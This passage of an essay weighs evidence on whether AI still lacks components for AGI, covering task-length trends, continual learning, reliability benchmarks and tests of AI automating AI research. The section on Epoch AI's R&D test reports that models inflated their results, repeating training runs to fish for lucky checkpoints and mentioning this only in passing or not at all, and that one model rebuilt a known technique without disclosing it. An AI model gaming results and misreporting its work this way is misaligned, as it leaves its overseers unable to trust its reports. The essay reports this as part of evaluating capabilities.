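Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, goes further in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), writing that AI can already automate a major component of AI research because it writes code and, increasingly, the tests that check it. He also cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

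Amodei and Clark have a financial interest in this view, but an independent organisation made the measurements. The success rate is the weaker point. A system that completes a 12-hour task half the time has shown it has the necessary skills, but an employer would still need to check every result.

### Continual learning

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) directly tested whether models learn from practice. The researchers chose Earthborne Rangers, a complex card-based game that few models would have learned from their training data. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. Each model played up to 30 times in a row, with the rulebook, a map and a database of the cards. The researchers encouraged it to take notes and told it that only its score in the last fifth of the playthroughs mattered.

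In July 2026 they reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had not improved at all. The models finished far below an experienced human player, who completed about 20 of the 21 objectives. The models also explored too little. A player chooses a deck of cards before each playthrough, and the models kept returning to a few types of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

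Poor note-taking was only part of the problem. When the researchers supplied a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later, more specific guide helped more.

By October GPT-6 Astra was achieving perfect scores in over half its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned, so the scores are weak evidence of learning in general. Stronger evidence came soon afterwards, when Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 became the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. They improved almost as much as people did, as Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. Models went from no improvement to nearly human improvement in about five months at most.

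*EdgeBench*, a benchmark from the Seed team at the Chinese company ByteDance, supports the same conclusion. It tests how agents learn during long runs on realistic tasks. Across successive generations of models, the speed of learning doubled about every three months. If that continued for a year, agents would learn about 16 times as fast.

A model can use information from earlier events without changing its weights. It can write notes or keep the events in its context, then read them later. Developers also use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. These methods work around the lack of continual learning. It is unclear whether they can replace it as carbon replaced lithium metal in battery anodes. Carbon stored much less lithium per gram, but enough to make a battery that people wanted.

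Critics of the workarounds make two objections. The first is that context is limited. *Continual Learning* notes that information disappears once a context is full, and gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. Khoja and Hiscott likewise think that long contexts will not be practical over weeks or months. The second objection is that remembering an event differs from learning from it. A person who practises a skill also gets better at related tasks, while a note helps only if it contains the right lesson and the reader can apply it. Patel's saxophone students have this problem no matter how many notes they can write.

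Better engineering could meet the first objection, since a robot can use an ordinary database to record which plants it has watered. The board game provides evidence on the second objection. In July, models gained little even from an expert's advice, but by the end of the year some were using their own experience to play better.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe the workarounds in a longer task. They put four agents into a newly generated world, on the Easy setting, and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents controlled their players by writing programs, and coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths, or about one death every three minutes. They succeeded because they could recover from their mistakes and keep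 to a plan for more than a day.

These results cover fairly short periods. Ten playthroughs of the board game would take a person 20 to 40 hours, about a work week. A new employee keeps improving for months and draws on lessons that nobody wrote down. Notes and shared memory now substitute for continual learning over days, but it is still uncertain whether they will over months. If they do, AGI may not need a separate discovery for continual learning.

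### Reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same ability with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

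The researchers sampled six answers to each question from 18 models. They used these to estimate the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that a model gets a whole group right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. The last column below is the first figure raised to the power of 16, which is what the second figure would be if errors occurred at random, with equal probability on every attempt.

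| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct | All 16, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The models did much better than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

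Neither half looks much like a missing ability. When one of the 12 best models failed a question in a group of four, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In those cases, the model could do that kind of task but failed one version of it.

People were not perfectly reliable either. Four people attempted one question from each group, using only pen and paper or a plain text editor, and answered 90.8% correctly. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single attempt. The comparison is rough because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved, chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and did not ask people to answer repeatedly.

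About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning helped little with these errors. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. But GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the visual tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month later, scored 90%. A gain that large between two closely related models suggests that reading pictures reliably does not need a new component.

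Bouchard sets a much higher standard, arguing that some jobs need systems to be right 99.999% of the time, if people are that reliable at them. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% is about 2,200 times what that standard allows. Its error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower, because the researchers picked questions that models tend to fail.

Long tasks make small error rates more serious. If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability r, the chance of completing them all without a mistake is rⁿ. For an even chance of getting through 1,000 steps, r has to be 99.93%. The Minecraft agents got through thousands of steps with a much worse record because the game showed them when something had gone wrong, and they could try again. If a step succeeds 90% of the time and a dependable check catches each failure, three attempts raise the success rate to:

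1 − (1 − 0.9)³ = 99.9%

The real benefit is smaller, because a model that fails once is more likely than usual to fail again on the same step. Still, checking and retrying can make up for a model's unreliability wherever a dependable check takes little effort. A programmer can run tests on code, and a mathematician can have a computer check a proof.

### Work that is hard to check

Many tasks have no such check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to continue improving quickly.

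The difference could come from training. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs a program that can mark each attempt, and nobody can write one that recognises a good research question or a wise business decision. If so, judgement about open-ended work may be a stronger candidate for a missing component than memory or reliability, though few lists include it. Hassabis comes closest to naming it, since he wants systems that invent their own hypotheses.

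AI systems already do useful work despite these gaps. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported results on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects. The researchers marked the models by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by one of the researchers' colleagues. The two models met about two-thirds of the requirements, so a person would still have had to finish or correct much of the work.

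Today's AI therefore has every component it needs to be a useful assistant. It may still lack something it needs to replace the person who checks its work, and AGI as defined here would have to replace that person in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

### Can AI find the missing parts itself?

If AI could do AI research on its own, a missing component would matter less, because AI systems could look for it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's October 2026 test of this ability. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

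Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But it also slowed training, and the researchers put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its repeats.

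SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data, which should have made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra got the best model score by partly rebuilding the technique, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the human result, so implementing a known idea was also difficult for them.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a more open-ended test that Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tried in July 2026. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both results.

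Expert reviewers found some of the agents' early ideas impressive. The agents soon dropped these ideas after testing them on poor or artificial data, and abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day. When automated reviews identified problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. These look like failures of judgement, since the agents had money and time left and had already received much of the criticism.

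Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results. Kapoor and Narayanan are also known to be sceptical of rapid AI self-improvement, and they acknowledge that their scepticism could have influenced the study. Epoch AI's experiment had a different design and a measurable goal, so its similar outcome makes the finding more believable.

Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, give the most recent figures, from 2 December 2026. Their benchmark has 45 research tasks, and each starts from a method that already works. The score is the share of the gap between that method and a perfect result that the agent closes:

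score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best possible result − starting result)

If the starting method solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the score is 63/89, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra. That average could be better than it seems, because a perfect result is often impossible. The announcement includes no score for human researchers. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%, which is more informative because the agents did much better on other tasks.

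AI does better when it has a clear target. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an AI system made one small program used in predicting protein structures more than 15% faster than the best human version. Expert engineers said its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed. In mathematics, Kelly and colleagues mention a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Proving a famous conjecture may need new ideas, but people have already stated the problem and a computer can check the answer, whereas nobody has stated the problem that way for researchers looking for a missing component of AGI.

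People and AI can still search for any missing components together. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers often use several coding agents at once to write code and run experiments, while people continue to set priorities and assess the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

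A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much such help can speed up the whole search:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the overall speed-up. If AI makes 80% of research a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only 4.8 times faster, because people still do the remaining 20% at the old pace. AI as Normal Technology uses the law to argue that explosive progress is unlikely while such bottlenecks remain. But with a 4.8-fold speed-up, a ten-year search would take about two years, which is a large change even without an automated researcher.

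### How fast are the experiments?

AI researchers can test many ideas faster than battery researchers could. If a cell takes an hour to charge and an hour to discharge, 500 cycles take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Tadiran's lithium-metal cell needed ten hours for each charge, so charging it 350 times took almost five months, not counting discharges. Testing many cells at once does not shorten the time needed to age each one.

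Each task in RSI Bench allows at most 12 hours of work on a single leading GPU. Epoch AI's budget is much larger, at 3,000 GPU-hours, but 100 GPUs would use it up in 30 hours if the experiments divided evenly among them. An AI research group can therefore try an idea and, if it fails, try another within a day or two.

The advantage shrinks when small experiments give misleading results. Some changes to a model's design matter only at large scale, and a full-scale training run is too slow and expensive to repeat for every idea. Continual learning is also hard to test quickly because it takes place over time. Researchers can speed up a board game or a simulated office, but they may have to wait six months to find out whether a system is still improving after six months of work with real customers.
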